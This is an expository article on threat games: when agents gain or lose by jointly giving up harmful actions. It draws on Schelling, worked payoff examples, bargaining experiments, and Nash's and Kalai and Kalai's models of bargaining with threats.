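# Agreements to give up harmful actions in threat games

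## What a threat game is and how a threat restricts an agent

A threat game is an interaction in which at least one party can take an action that harms another, and can make this depend on what the other does. For example, a union can call a strike, a firm can start a price war, and a state can bomb its neighbour's cities. The harmful action usually hurts the party that takes it as well, and that party would often rather not take it. It makes the threat because the other side may give up something it prefers in order to escape the harm. When two parties can threaten each other in this way, both may give up something they want. One remedy is for both to agree never to use the harmful action. Game theorists use the term "disarmament" for a player's commitment, made before play begins, never to use a certain action, even when no weapons are involved.

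The term "disarmament" comes from arms control, as does much of the thinking behind it. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out how threats and promises operate in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the historian Fontaine, policy discussion at the time focused on how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world", and Schelling answered that it could do so by restricting its own choices. *The Strategy of Conflict* also considers how a ceiling on missiles could make a country less safe by weakening deterrence, because the country needs enough missiles left after a first strike to retaliate. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that the game theory John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed from the 1960s on grew out of Schelling's questions about who can bind himself,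 and how. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) extended disarmament to two-player games in general. Its civilian example is two companies that could seriously damage each other with their patents and that reduce the risk through a sequence of legal agreements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) includes the case in which each player announces that it will not use a certain action if the other announces the same, and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept to it.

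The subject has drawn attention in AI research because software agents may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. In a 2019 research agenda, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a non-profit organisation, considered that advanced AI systems might be transparent to one another and able to modify themselves or build elaborate commitment devices. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point to smart contracts (programs that execute an agreement automatically) and trusted hardware as ways to delegate even complicated conditional commitments to a machine. Both works describe prospects, not observed systems. An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can equally prove that it will carry out a threat, which Dafoe and colleagues count among the possible downsides of their own programme.

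### The example and the terms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome.

Suppose two agents, A and B, are companies that each want to launch a product. Launching gains a company b = 3 and costs the other e = 1 in lost customers. Holding back brings 0. After both have chosen, each sees what the other did and can harm it, for instance with a patent suit. Doing so costs the company that inflicts the harm c = 1 and the victim h = 5.

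Without the harmful action, an agent gets 3 more by acting on its preference than by holding back, whatever the other does. Acting is therefore a dominant action, which means it does better than the alternatives against everything the other player might do. So both agents act, and each gets 3 - 1 = 2.

Now suppose that the suits are possible and that each agent has made a binding commitment to harm the other if the other acts. A binding commitment is a promise that an agent cannot break, or would lose more than it gained by breaking. If B holds back, A gets 3 - 5 = -2 by acting and 0 by holding back. If B acts, A loses 1 from B's action and another 1 from punishing B, so A gets -2 by holding back and -4 by acting. Holding back is now the dominant action, by a margin of h - b = 2. Both agents hold back and get 0, and neither sues. The table gives A's payoff first.

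| What the agents do | No harmful action | Each has bound itself to harm an agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A acts, B holds back | 3, -1 | -2, -2 |
| A holds back, B acts | -1, 3 | -2, -2 |
| Both act | 2, 2 | -4, -4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. "Both act" is the only equilibrium in the middle column, and "both hold back" is the only equilibrium in the right-hand column. Myerson's basic reason for predicting an equilibrium is that if everybody believed any other prediction, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the prediction would fail. This argument is strong when a game has one equilibrium, but it gives no guidance on which to predict when there are several.

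An agent's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself however the other agent plays. Deng and Conitzer define it formally as the best worst case over all the strategies the agent could choose. In the example, the security level is 2 without the harmful action, since an agent that acts gets at least 2. If both agents are free to use the harmful action, it falls to -3, because the worst case for an agent that acts is that the other also acts and then harms it (3 - 1 - 5). Doing this harm would lower the other agent's own payoff, and it may have no motive to do so, but the security level is calculated without considering motives.

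### Why a costly threat needs something behind it

The outcomes in the right-hand column depend on the assumption that the agents had bound themselves in advance. If they had not, B could still respond to A's launch with a suit that makes B lose 1 and A lose 5. But the suit would not undo the launch, so B would not sue if it cared only about its own payoff in this one encounter. A can foresee this, so it launches. Schelling considered it the distinctive feature of such threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the harm, either before the event or after it. The threatener has an incentive only to bind itself in advance, because it achieves its aim by making the threat, not by carrying it out.

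Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out threats that an agent would not carry out. Suppose both agents plan to hold back and to harm the other if it acts, with no commitment behind the plan. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody acts, so the plan to punish never lowers anyone's payoff, and an agent that acted instead would expect -2. Selten's refinement, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is what remains of the game after any sequence of moves, including sequences that the plans would never produce. In the subgame after A has acted, harming A would lower B's payoff by 1 and holding back would not lower it, so B would not harm A. In every subgame perfect equilibrium, both agents act and neither harms the other, so each gets 2. The Effective Altruism Foundation concludes that, on this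 analysis, rational agents who meet once never carry out such threats.

An agreement to give up a harmful action matters only if the threat is credible, meaning that the other side has reason to believe the harm will follow. Giving up an action that nobody would use changes nothing. The most direct source of credibility is commitment, which Schelling describes as a penalty that a party visibly attaches to its own failure to follow through. In the example, B must stand to lose more than c = 1 by letting A off. B might place a bet with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out threats. Such commitments are weaker than they look, because A can offer the third party a modest sum to release B, and the negotiation then starts again with the third party included.

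Some early game theorists, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa among them, held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. Schelling disagreed, and the example bears him out. Raise c from 1 to 20. B now needs a penalty above 20 to be believed, but if it has one, A still faces a choice between -2 and 0 and still holds back, and B never pays the 20. (In John Nash's model of bargaining, relative damage does count, since threats there shift what each side gets if no agreement is reached.)

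Reputation can stand in for a formal commitment. An insurance company that threatens to sue over a car accident is more convincing than a private citizen, because its response will affect how people treat it in later accidents. If B punishes A once, B loses 1. But B avoids losing e = 1 each time A, or someone who saw the punishment, holds back because of it, so two such occasions more than make up for the loss. Schelling recommends breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can show on the first few transgressions what will happen on the rest. Reputation supports a threat less well when both sides can foresee the last encounter, because B's reputation is of no further use after it.

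The remaining source is spite, which means valuing another's loss for its own sake. An agent that values each unit of the other's loss at more than c/h = 0.2 units of its own gains by punishing, so it needs no commitment. Schelling noted that a party can get the same effect by deliberately giving sadists the authority to punish. People who are not sadists also punish at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, and people typically refuse unfair splits. The Effective Altruism Foundation treats such a refusal as equivalent to carrying out a threat in a one-shot game. Schelling preferred the word "warning" for cases where the threatener would want to do the harm when the time came, but "threat" can cover both cases because the target faces the same calculation.

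It remains to explain why an agent would bind itself to something so unpleasant. Suppose that A alone does so. B holds back, A acts freely, and A gets 3 while B gets -1. The whole choice looks like this, again with A's payoff first:

| | B binds itself to the threat | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself to the threat | 0, 0 | 3, -1 |
| A does not | -1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by binding itself, and the same holds for B. Both therefore bind themselves and end up with 0 when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's dominant action leads to a result that is worse for both than another possible result. Mutual threats can therefore arise between agents whose only conflict is over the small cost e, and neither will drop its threat alone.

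The table also assumes that each side learns of the other's commitment before it acts. Schelling imagined parties who bargain by letter, where each may already have signed a commitment when the other's letter arrives. If A and B have each committed both to act and to punish, and learn of the other's commitment too late, they end up in the worst cell of the first table, where each gets -4.

### How likely the harm has to be

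Few threats are certain. Let p be the probability that an agent that acts will suffer the harm. Acting then yields b - ph, here 3 - 5p, against 0 for holding back. The threat restricts the agent only if

p × h > b,

which in the example means p above 3/5 = 0.6. The other agent's choice does not affect the threshold, since it adds the same loss to both of A's options. Schelling derived the condition in a slightly different notation. He set the gain from defying the threat at 1 and the payoff after punishment at -X, and found that the probability must exceed 1/(1 + X). This is b/h with b = 1 and h = 1 + X.

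The probability p may reflect a deliberate lottery, a commitment device that sometimes fails, or doubt. A decides based on what it believes p to be, but the harm it can expect depends on the actual p. A threat too weak to restrict anyone can still do a lot of damage. If both agents act and each carries out its threat with probability p, each expects 2 - 6p, because with probability p it suffers the harm and with the same probability it loses utility by inflicting it. At p = 0.5 this is -1. When p is between one third and 0.6, both agents act and both do worse than they would under threats that were certain to be carried out.

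A threatener may choose a probability of harm below 1 because threats can fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The message may not arrive, or the threatener may have misjudged what the other agent wants. In the example, the threatener saves e = 1 and loses nothing if the threat works, but loses c = 1 if it fails and the threatener carries it out. If r is the probability of such a failure, a threat of certain harm is worth making only when r is below 0.5. A threat with the probability of harm reduced to just above 0.6 still restricts the other agent, and is worth making for values of r up to almost 0.625.

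A threat also contains a promise not to harm an agent that complies, because an agent that will suffer the harm either way has no reason to comply. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it implies that those who give way will not be destroyed. If an agent that complies still suffers the harm with probability q, the condition becomes (p - q) × h > b. With q = 0.5, even certain punishment (p = 1) would not restrict the agents in the example, since (1 - 0.5) × 5 = 2.5 is less than 3.

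If B threatens A, B has to carry out the threat only if A doesn't comply, but if B promises A something for complying, B has to deliver when A complies, so anything B promises beyond what is needed is wasted. B's threat would be worth little if A could talk B out of it, whereas the recipient of a promise should be able to insist on it or waive it. Schelling regarded a corporation's right to be sued as an asset for this reason, since nobody would lend the corporation money without it. Enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish a breach and a way to detect one. Promises to disarm are difficult on both counts, because states have no court above them and can hide weapons.

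### Removing the threat, freeing the agents and making them better off

If A and B both agree to give up the harmful action and keep the agreement, their payoffs rise from 0 to 2. The agreement removes the threat, leaves the agents free to act on their preferences, and makes them better off. These effects occur together because of the numbers in this example, so anyone designing such an agreement has to check each one separately.

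Suppose that each company could also harm the other through a price war that costs the victim 4, and has committed to using that threat as well. An agreement that covers only the patent suits would remove one threat but leave both companies restricted, since acting would still yield 3 - 4 = -1. Suppose instead that the original threats had a probability of 0.5. Both companies would then act even without the agreement, so it would not change what they do, but it would prevent the suits and raise each company's expected payoff from -1 to 2.

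Removing mutual threats can leave both agents worse off. Suppose each agent's action reduces the other's payoff by e = 4 instead of 1. Acting is still dominant once the threats are gone, so both agents act, and each gets 3 - 4 = -1 instead of the 0 they got under mutual threats. The threats had protected each agent from the other's action. Schelling counted most of organised society's threats to prosecute crimes among the threats that his theory explains, and few people would sign an agreement to abolish those. Because e does not appear in the condition p × h > b, knowing that a threat restricts two agents is not enough to tell whether they would gain by giving it up.

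## Checking whether the agents would be better off without the harmful action

To find out whether two agents would gain by giving up a threat, one has to know what each gets while the harmful action is available and what each would get without it. The check takes three steps:

1. Solve the game with the harmful action in it. Work out which threats are credible, what each agent does in view of them, and what payoff it ends up with.
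2. Take the harmful action out, leave everything else as it was, and solve the game again.
3. Subtract each agent's payoff in step 1 from its payoff in step 2. The agent gains from the agreement if the difference is positive.

Step 3 needs a separate answer for each agent, because either can refuse to sign. A gain in their total payoff is enough only if the agent that gains can compensate the agent that loses.

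In the example, each agent gets 0 while the threats are effective. Without them both act, and each gets b - e, its own gain from acting minus the cost of the other's action. The agreement therefore frees both agents whenever the threats were effective, but it benefits them only if

b > e.

With b = 3 and e = 1, each agent gains 2. This condition does not depend on the harm h or the cost c of inflicting it. A threat of ruin therefore leaves the agents as well off as a threat just large enough to deter, as long as both threats work and nobody carries them out.

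If the threats are too weak to deter, however, both agents act with or without the agreement, so b and e cancel out of the comparison. The agreement spares each agent an expected loss of p × (h + c) = 6p from punishment, so both gain whatever the value of e. Two agents may therefore be better off giving up a weak threat in a situation where they would be better off keeping an effective one.

The agents can have different values of b and e. Suppose each agent gains 3 by acting, B's action harms A by 5, and A's action harms B by 2. If both give up their harmful actions, A gains 5 - 3 = 2 and B loses 3 - 2 = 1. B would refuse this agreement unless A also paid B more than 1, and A would still come out ahead if the payment were less than 2.

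Step 1 may also have several solutions. If neither agent has bound itself to its threat, the game with the harmful action has one Nash equilibrium in which both hold back and get 0, and another in which both act and get 2. In a third, only A plans to punish, B gives way, and A gets 3 while B gets -1. Without the harmful action, each gets 2. So A gains 2 from the agreement, gains nothing, or loses 1, depending on which equilibrium the agents would otherwise have played. Judging the agreement therefore requires evidence about how the agents actually behave, not just a solution concept.

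### When the threat was supporting cooperation

If each agent's action costs the other e = 4 instead of 1, effective threats protect both agents. The table gives A's payoff first.

| What the agents do | No harmful action | Each has bound itself to harm an agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A acts, B holds back | 3, -4 | -2, -5 |
| A holds back, B acts | -4, 3 | -5, -2 |
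| Both act | -1, -1 | -7, -7 |

Without threats, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents act and get -1. The threats prevented this outcome, so an agreement to drop them would free both agents from being threatened but lower each agent's payoff by 1.

We can't infer from the agents' eagerness to threaten each other whether the threats help or harm them. Whether or not the other agent has bound itself to a threat, an agent that does so gains e because the other then holds back. Both agents therefore bind themselves to threats whether e is 1 or 4. This lowers their payoffs from 2 to 0 when e = 1 but raises them from -1 to 0 when e = 4.

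One remedy is to keep the threats. Another is to replace them with a binding promise by each agent not to act. Acting always brings an extra 3, so the promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 3. The agents then get 0, as they did under the threats. An advantage of the promise is that its penalty can be a fine, which somebody receives, whereas an agent that carries out the threat in the example destroys 5 of the other's payoff and 1 of its own.

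The comparison counts only the payoffs of the agents in the game. If A and B are companies that would ruin each other's margins by launching their products, a promise not to launch benefits both but leaves their customers with less choice. A court might well refuse to enforce it. Anyone judging such an agreement on behalf of the public also has to count the customers' gains and losses.

### Threats that go off by mistake

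In the cases so far, an effective threat harms nobody, because nobody acts and nobody punishes. But a device may misfire, or an agent may wrongly believe that the other has acted. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system showed Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov five attacking American missiles. He decided that it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. He later said that he had based this decision on "a guess", according to Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) in *Arms Races and Conflict*.

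Let q be the probability that an agent carries out its threat by mistake although the other has held back. Each agent then loses h = 5 with probability q, when the other's threat goes off, and c = 1 with probability q, when its own does. The expected loss is 6q. With e = 4, keeping the threats yields -6q and giving them up yields -1, so giving them up is better if

q > (e - b)/(h + c) = 1/6.

When e is below b, mistakes strengthen the case for an agreement. For example, if e = 1, they raise the gain from 2 to 2 + 6q.

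Mistakes also weaken the deterrent. Even if punishment for acting is certain, the threat deters the agents only while (1 - q) × h > b, which in the example means q below 0.4. When q is between 1/6 and 0.4, the threats work as intended and both agents hold back, but both would be better off without the threats. Above 0.4, the agents act, get punished, and end up with -7 each.

The size of the harm did not affect the earlier condition, but it matters a good deal here. If h were 50 and c were 10, the threats would deter no better than before, because 5 was already enough. But the agents could now tolerate a mistake only once in 60 rounds instead of once in 6. The formula also requires q to cover the same period as the payoffs. If 0 and -1 are yearly results, q is the probability of a mistake within a year. A device that misfires once in a decade (q = 0.1) would then pass in the original example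 but fail by a wide margin in the example with the larger harm.

### When only one agent can do harm

Suppose A can harm B, but B cannot harm A. With e = 1 again, B holds back for fear of the harm and A acts freely, so A gets 3 and B gets -1. These payoffs are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without an agreement. If A gave up its threat, both would act and each get 2. B would gain 3 and A would lose 1, so A will not sign unless B compensates it.

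Let t be the payment from B to A. A ends up with 2 + t and needs more than 3, so t must exceed 1. B ends up with 2 - t and needs more than -1, so t must be below 3. If they split the gain evenly, B pays 2, so A gets 4 and B gets 0, each 1 more than at the disagreement point.

In general, A loses e by giving up its threat and B gains b, so a payment can leave both better off only if b > e. With e = 4, A would lose 4 and B would gain only 3, so no payment could benefit both. The same condition applies in the symmetric case, although there the agents gain without any payment.

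| Case | With the harmful action | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can harm, e = 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | +2, +2 |
| Both can harm, e = 4 | 0, 0 | -1, -1 | -1, -1 |
| Both can harm, e = 4, mistakes with q = 0.25 | -1.5, -1.5 | -1, -1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| Only A can harm, e = 1 | 3, -1 | 2, 2 | -1, +3 |
| Only A can harm, e = 4 | 3, -4 | -1, -1 | -4, +3 |

If B compensates A for dropping a threat, other agents learn that they can profit from having one. The calculation takes A's ability to harm as given, which is reasonable if A has been armed for decades but much less reasonable if A recently acquired the weapon in order to be paid to give it up.

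### Bargaining over a one-lane road

The calculations assume that the agents see what is in their interest and do it. An experimenter can instead have some people play the game with the harmful action available and others play without it, then compare what the two groups earn.

The best-known experiment of this kind is the trucking game, which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss introduced in 1960 and returned to in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (1962). *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game* (Mack, 1969) describes the rules. Two players each run a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earn 60 cents per trip minus 1 cent for every second the trip takes. Their short routes run in opposite directions over the same one-lane stretch of road. If the trucks meet there, one has to back up or both stand still and lose money. Each player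 also has a private alternative route, but it is so long that a player who takes it can expect to lose at least 10 cents.

The harmful action is closing a gate on the one-lane road to block the other player's truck. Deutsch and Krauss compared pairs in which neither player had a gate, pairs in which only one player, Acme, had one, and pairs in which both did. Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made a combined average of about 2 dollars in imaginary money, while pairs with one gate lost about 4 dollars and pairs with two gates lost nearly 9.

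When only one player had a gate, that player did better than the other. But the player without a gate still did better than players did when both had gates. So a person whose opponent could make threats was better off unable to threaten back. The example gives the opposite result, since an agent that cannot threaten back gets -1 and an agent that can gets 0. Mutual threats lead both agents in the example to hold back, but in the trucking game they led to closed gates and stationary trucks.

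*The Face of Bargaining* reports that players who were free to communicate did no better than players who could not. Compulsory communication improved results only when just one player could make threats. Deutsch and Krauss had assumed that people in a conflict of interest will use a means of threatening if they have one, and that those threatened will see the threat as hostile and resist or threaten back. In *Social Psychological Threat Research*, a review of the field, Ramsey (1974) considers their results strong support for both assumptions.

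Other psychologists were less convinced. Borah repeated the experiment in 1963 and concluded that the earlier results probably came from the length of the path and from conditions that were not properly comparable. In another experiment, he found that letting players deliver an electric shock made no significant difference to what they earned. Kelley, and Gallo and McClintock, raised further difficulties. However, Gallo found a similar effect of threats in a pilot study that presented the game as a table of choices and payoffs alongside a road map. Froman and Cohen (1969) designed a different bargaining game to avoid the faults that critics had identified. According to Mack, their data still strongly supported the claim that having threats available makes bargaining less efficient.

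Evidence from players who chose whether to threaten is harder to use. Meeker, Shure and Moore (1964) let pairs of players threaten each other and found that pairs in which neither did so earned more together than pairs in which at least one did. But Mack adds that this seemed to depend mainly on whether the experimenters had paired people with cooperative dispositions. Such people might have earned more with or without threats, so the difference does not show how removing the threats would have affected the others. Meeker and colleagues also found that a quick and consistent counter-threat could contain a belligerent player, while hesitation made escalation more likely.

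The harm done by two-sided threats also depended on the rest of the game. Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) removed the alternative route, so that neither player could avoid dealing with the other. According to Ramsey, two-sided threats did not necessarily hurt the players in this version, but worked more as signals and could increase cooperation in the short run. Deutsch himself wrote in 1973 that the damage could be avoided, and that people may accept a threat they regard as legitimate, for example because the person making it has higher status or greater need.

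### An arms race with nothing to fight over

Players in the trucking game competed over a road, but Abbink and colleagues gave players weapons without any conflict of interest. They paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery that did not depend on the other player. A player could also spend 1 dollar on a weapon, which the instructions called a token, and 1.50 dollars on a strike. The victim of a successful strike lost all previous lottery earnings and 90 percent of later ones, and could no longer strike.

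A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more weapons than the other player. With equal numbers it ruined both players, and with fewer it ruined only the attacker. Even a successful strike gained the attacker no money, so a player interested only in money would not strike in the last round. Since nobody expects a strike in the last round, players have no reason to buy a weapon in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody buys weapons or strikes.

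The students did not play the equilibrium, in which steps 1 and 2 give the same payoffs and an agreement to give up strikes would be pointless. When both players could see each other's weapons, one of them struck in 13 of 29 pairs, and the average player spent 7.22 dollars on weapons, between 18 and 35 percent of what 12 lotteries could pay. In another 12 pairs, both players bought a weapon in every round, so the numbers stayed equal and nobody struck. Each of these players spent 12 dollars on weapons they would not have needed if both had been unable to strike.

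Abbink and colleagues varied the conditions in three ways:

| Condition | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Both see each other's weapons | 13 of 29 | 7.22 dollars |
| Weapons are hidden | 3 of 29 | 7.60 dollars |
| One player starts half a weapon ahead | 21 of 30 | 2.43 dollars |
| Half a weapon ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 | 3.27 dollars |

Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer, since an attacker could no longer be sure of winning, but it did not reduce average spending. One of the three strikes in this condition came in the first round, before anybody could own a weapon, and ruined both players. The player who ordered it later said it had been a mistake, so q is not zero even among students who have just spent 25 minutes on instructions and a comprehension quiz.

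A lasting imbalance reduced spending, but strikes occurred in 70 percent of the pairs, compared with 45 percent in the condition with visible weapons and an equal start. The difference in strikes is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). The lower spending is not much of a saving, because a player who is ruined early can no longer take part in the race.

In the trade condition, the experimenters kept the imbalance and let the players bargain in each round over 7 dollars, which was always more than their two lottery payoffs combined. A strike ended the bargaining for good, so players now had something to lose by striking. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 percent, but players still bought weapons at about the same rate. Trade made the weapons less dangerous, but removing them would still have saved each player about 3 dollars.

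Fear of attack probably explains much of the buying, and a wish to hurt may explain a few strikes in the last round. Behaviour matters more than motive for the before-and-after comparison. Where there is evidence of how people act under a threat, step 1 should use that evidence instead of the equilibrium.

### Punishment that keeps people contributing

Economists have also found threats that people are better off keeping. They usually study these with the public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four people each received 20 tokens per round. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including its contributor.

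A person who withholds a token keeps 1 and forgoes 0.4, so the gain is b = 0.6. If the other three each withhold a token, the person loses 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which corresponds to e and is twice b. If everybody contributes everything, each person gets 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each gets 20. An effective threat against people who withhold their tokens would be worth up to 12 tokens per person per round, before subtracting the cost of any punishment.

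In repeated public goods games without punishment, contributions usually start at a moderate level and decline. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. Their lower contributions in each round lead everyone to expect less in the next.

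Fehr and Gächter let group members see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. Punishing costs money and brings no material benefit, so a selfish person would never do it, and by the standard argument the threat is not credible. But people punished heavily, and they punished more severely the further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose, and they came close to the maximum in groups that stayed together. Earnings took longer to rise. In early rounds the punishments cost the groups more than the additional contributions were worth, and people who could punish did not earn more than those who couldn't until towards the end. A comparison based on the first few rounds would therefore have favoured an agreement to give up punishment.

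Experimenters can ask people directly which of the two they prefer. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose at the start of each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end almost everybody had joined it, and its members contributed nearly all their tokens, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to nothing. The participants could see what people in both groups earned. They came to accept a threat against themselves because it also applied to everybody else, as one would expect from the calculation with e = 4.

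### Why threats helped in some experiments and hurt in others

Differences in what the threats deterred explain much of the disagreement between these results. In the public goods game, a person who acts selfishly gains 0.6 per token but loses 1.2 when everyone else does the same, so punishment prevents behaviour that leaves the whole group worse off. In the arms race, one player's lottery earnings cost the other nothing, so e was 0. The weapons protected people only against other weapons, and the players could have given up strikes without losing anything they valued for its financial return.

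The trucking game is closer to the arms race than to the public goods game. A player who goes first makes the other wait, which costs the other player 1 cent per second, but if both insist on going first, they block each other and lose money until one gives way. They therefore have a reason to take turns even without gates. The gates gave them another way to stop traffic and didn't prevent anything costly enough to justify that. Geiwitz (1967), by contrast, studied threats in a prisoner's dilemma, where unrestrained behaviour leaves both players worse off. Ramsey reports that two-sided threats improved outcomes in that game.

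It also matters how often people carry out the harm. Once contributions in the public goods game are high, there is little left to punish, and a threat that nobody has to carry out does the players little harm. The gates in the trucking game stayed in use, so the players suffered the harm without getting the restraint that would have made the threat worthwhile. The gates therefore resemble the weak threats described earlier, which are worth giving up whatever the value of e. The punishments in the public goods game also fell mainly on people who had contributed less than the rest, and Deutsch's remark about legitimacy may explain why they responded by contributing more.

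These explanations fit the results, but the experiments do not isolate them. The trucking game used imaginary money, while the later experiments paid in cash. The experiments also differed in how participants could harm each other and in whether they played in pairs or larger groups. A cleaner test would keep the same harmful action throughout and raise e from below b to above it. If the condition is right, people should earn more without the harmful action when e is low and more with it when e is high. The change should come near e = b, or at a higher value of e if people often punish by mistake.

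## Why a party may refuse: a stronger threat or a wish to harm

An agreement can raise the agents' total payoff and still fail because one of them won't sign it. That agent may be using its threat to get a better deal than it could without the threat, or it may value the other agent's losses for their own sake. Compensation can persuade either kind of agent to sign, but the amount needed and the side effects of providing it differ between the two.

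### What a threat is worth in bargaining

So far, A and B have mostly reacted to each other's threats without negotiating. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set out the version for agents that can pay each other in money or something equally easy to hand over. It has two stages:

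1. Each agent declares a threat, which is the strategy it will use if the talks fail. The payoffs from the two declared strategies form the disagreement point.
2. The agents agree on the actions that give the largest total payoff, and use a payment to split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

Let M be the largest total payoff, and let dA and dB be the two payoffs at the disagreement point. The agents gain M - dA - dB by agreeing. A gets dA plus half of this gain, which comes to

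(M + dA - dB)/2,

and B gets (M - dA + dB)/2. Only the difference between dA and dB affects how they share M. A therefore chooses the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, and B chooses the one that makes it as small as possible. A may well choose a threat that lowers its own payoff, provided that it lowers B's payoff by more.

The contest over the difference is a zero-sum game, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved that every such game has a value v, meaning that A can guarantee itself at least v and B can prevent A from getting more than v. The final payoffs are therefore (M + v)/2 for A and (M - v)/2 for B.

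Suppose, as before, that each agent gains 3 by acting and the other loses 1. But A can now inflict a harm of 5, and B only a harm of 2. An agent that inflicts harm loses 1 itself.

| If the talks fail | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on the difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | +3 | -1 | +4 |
| A harms B | -1 | -5 | +4 |
| B acts | -1 | +3 | -4 |
| B harms A | -2 | -1 | -1 |

These effects add up, so neither agent's best threat depends on what the other declares. Each threatens both to act and to do harm, and v = 4 + 4 - 4 - 1 = 3. If the talks failed, A would get -1 and B would get -4. They do better if both act and neither does harm, which yields M = 4. A then gets (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and B gets (4 - 3)/2 = 0.5, so B pays A 1.5.

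Without the harmful actions, v is 0 and each agent gets 2. A would lose 1.5 if both agents gave up their threats, so it refuses, even though it has no wish to harm B. A is willing to promise not to harm B as part of the deal it expects to reach, but not before B has agreed to compensate it for that promise.

The amount an agent loses by carrying out its threat matters here, although it made no difference when an agent could bind itself and leave the other to comply. Suppose that harming B lowers A's own payoff by 3 instead of 1. The threat now adds only 2 to the difference, so v falls to 1 and A gets 2.5. If harming B lowers A's payoff by 5, the threat adds nothing, and A gets 1.5 while B gets 2.5. A would then welcome a ban on harmful actions, and B would refuse it. In general, define an agent's surplus as the harm it can inflict minus what it loses by inflicting it. The agent with the larger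 surplus refuses the ban, because it would lose half the difference between the two surpluses. In the original case the surpluses are 4 for A and 1 for B, so A would lose 1.5.

Kohlberg and Neyman give an example of a threat that would not be credible without a commitment. In the only equilibrium, one player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The player who gets 1 can reduce both payoffs to 0, but would lose by doing so. In Nash's model, this threat still earns that player a side payment, which leaves each player with 3. When Kohlberg and Neyman make the threat more harmful to the player who uses it, that player's payoff falls to 2.5.

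### The coco value and its limits

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call these payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They split each outcome's payoffs into an equal share of the total and an adjustment for the difference between the players. The equal shares form a cooperative game, in which both players want the same thing, and the adjustments form a competitive, zero-sum game. In the example, the cooperative game is worth 2 to each agent, and the competitive game transfers 1.5 from B to A.

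The competitive part need not involve anything people would ordinarily call a threat. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or at a beach with 200. One earns 3 dollars per customer and the other 1 dollar. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn 300 and 100 dollars. They could earn 680 in total if the vendor with the higher margin had the beach to himself and the other sold at the airport. The coco value gives him 440 dollars and her 240, so he pays her 160 to stay at the airport. A ban on slashing tyres would not change this bargain, because her bargaining power comes from being able to sell hot dogs on the beach.

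Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom requires the players to reach the largest possible total payoff. Under another, taking an action away from a player can never raise that player's value. An agent that expects an arbitrator to apply the coco value therefore has no reason to disarm on its own. Schelling's bargainers, by contrast, often gain by restricting their own choices, because nobody has promised them an equal share of the gain from agreeing.

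The theory assumes binding agreements, side payments, and players who care only about their average payoff, not about risk. Kalai and Kalai address much of their discussion to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair result, and they do not claim to describe what people do. The payoffs of 3.5 and 0.5 are therefore a benchmark for what A could reasonably demand, but a stubborn or badly informed agent may demand something else.

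### What is left to gain from an agreement

If bargaining works as smoothly as in this model, giving up harmful actions cannot benefit both agents. The largest total payoff never involves harm, so M is 4 with or without the harmful actions, and whatever B gains from a ban, A loses. Even equally strong agents gain nothing, since with harms of 5 on both sides, v is 0 and each gets 2 whether they ban the harmful actions beforehand or negotiate under threat. The earlier calculation gave a gain of 2 for each only under the assumption that the threats would make the agents hold back instead of negotiating.

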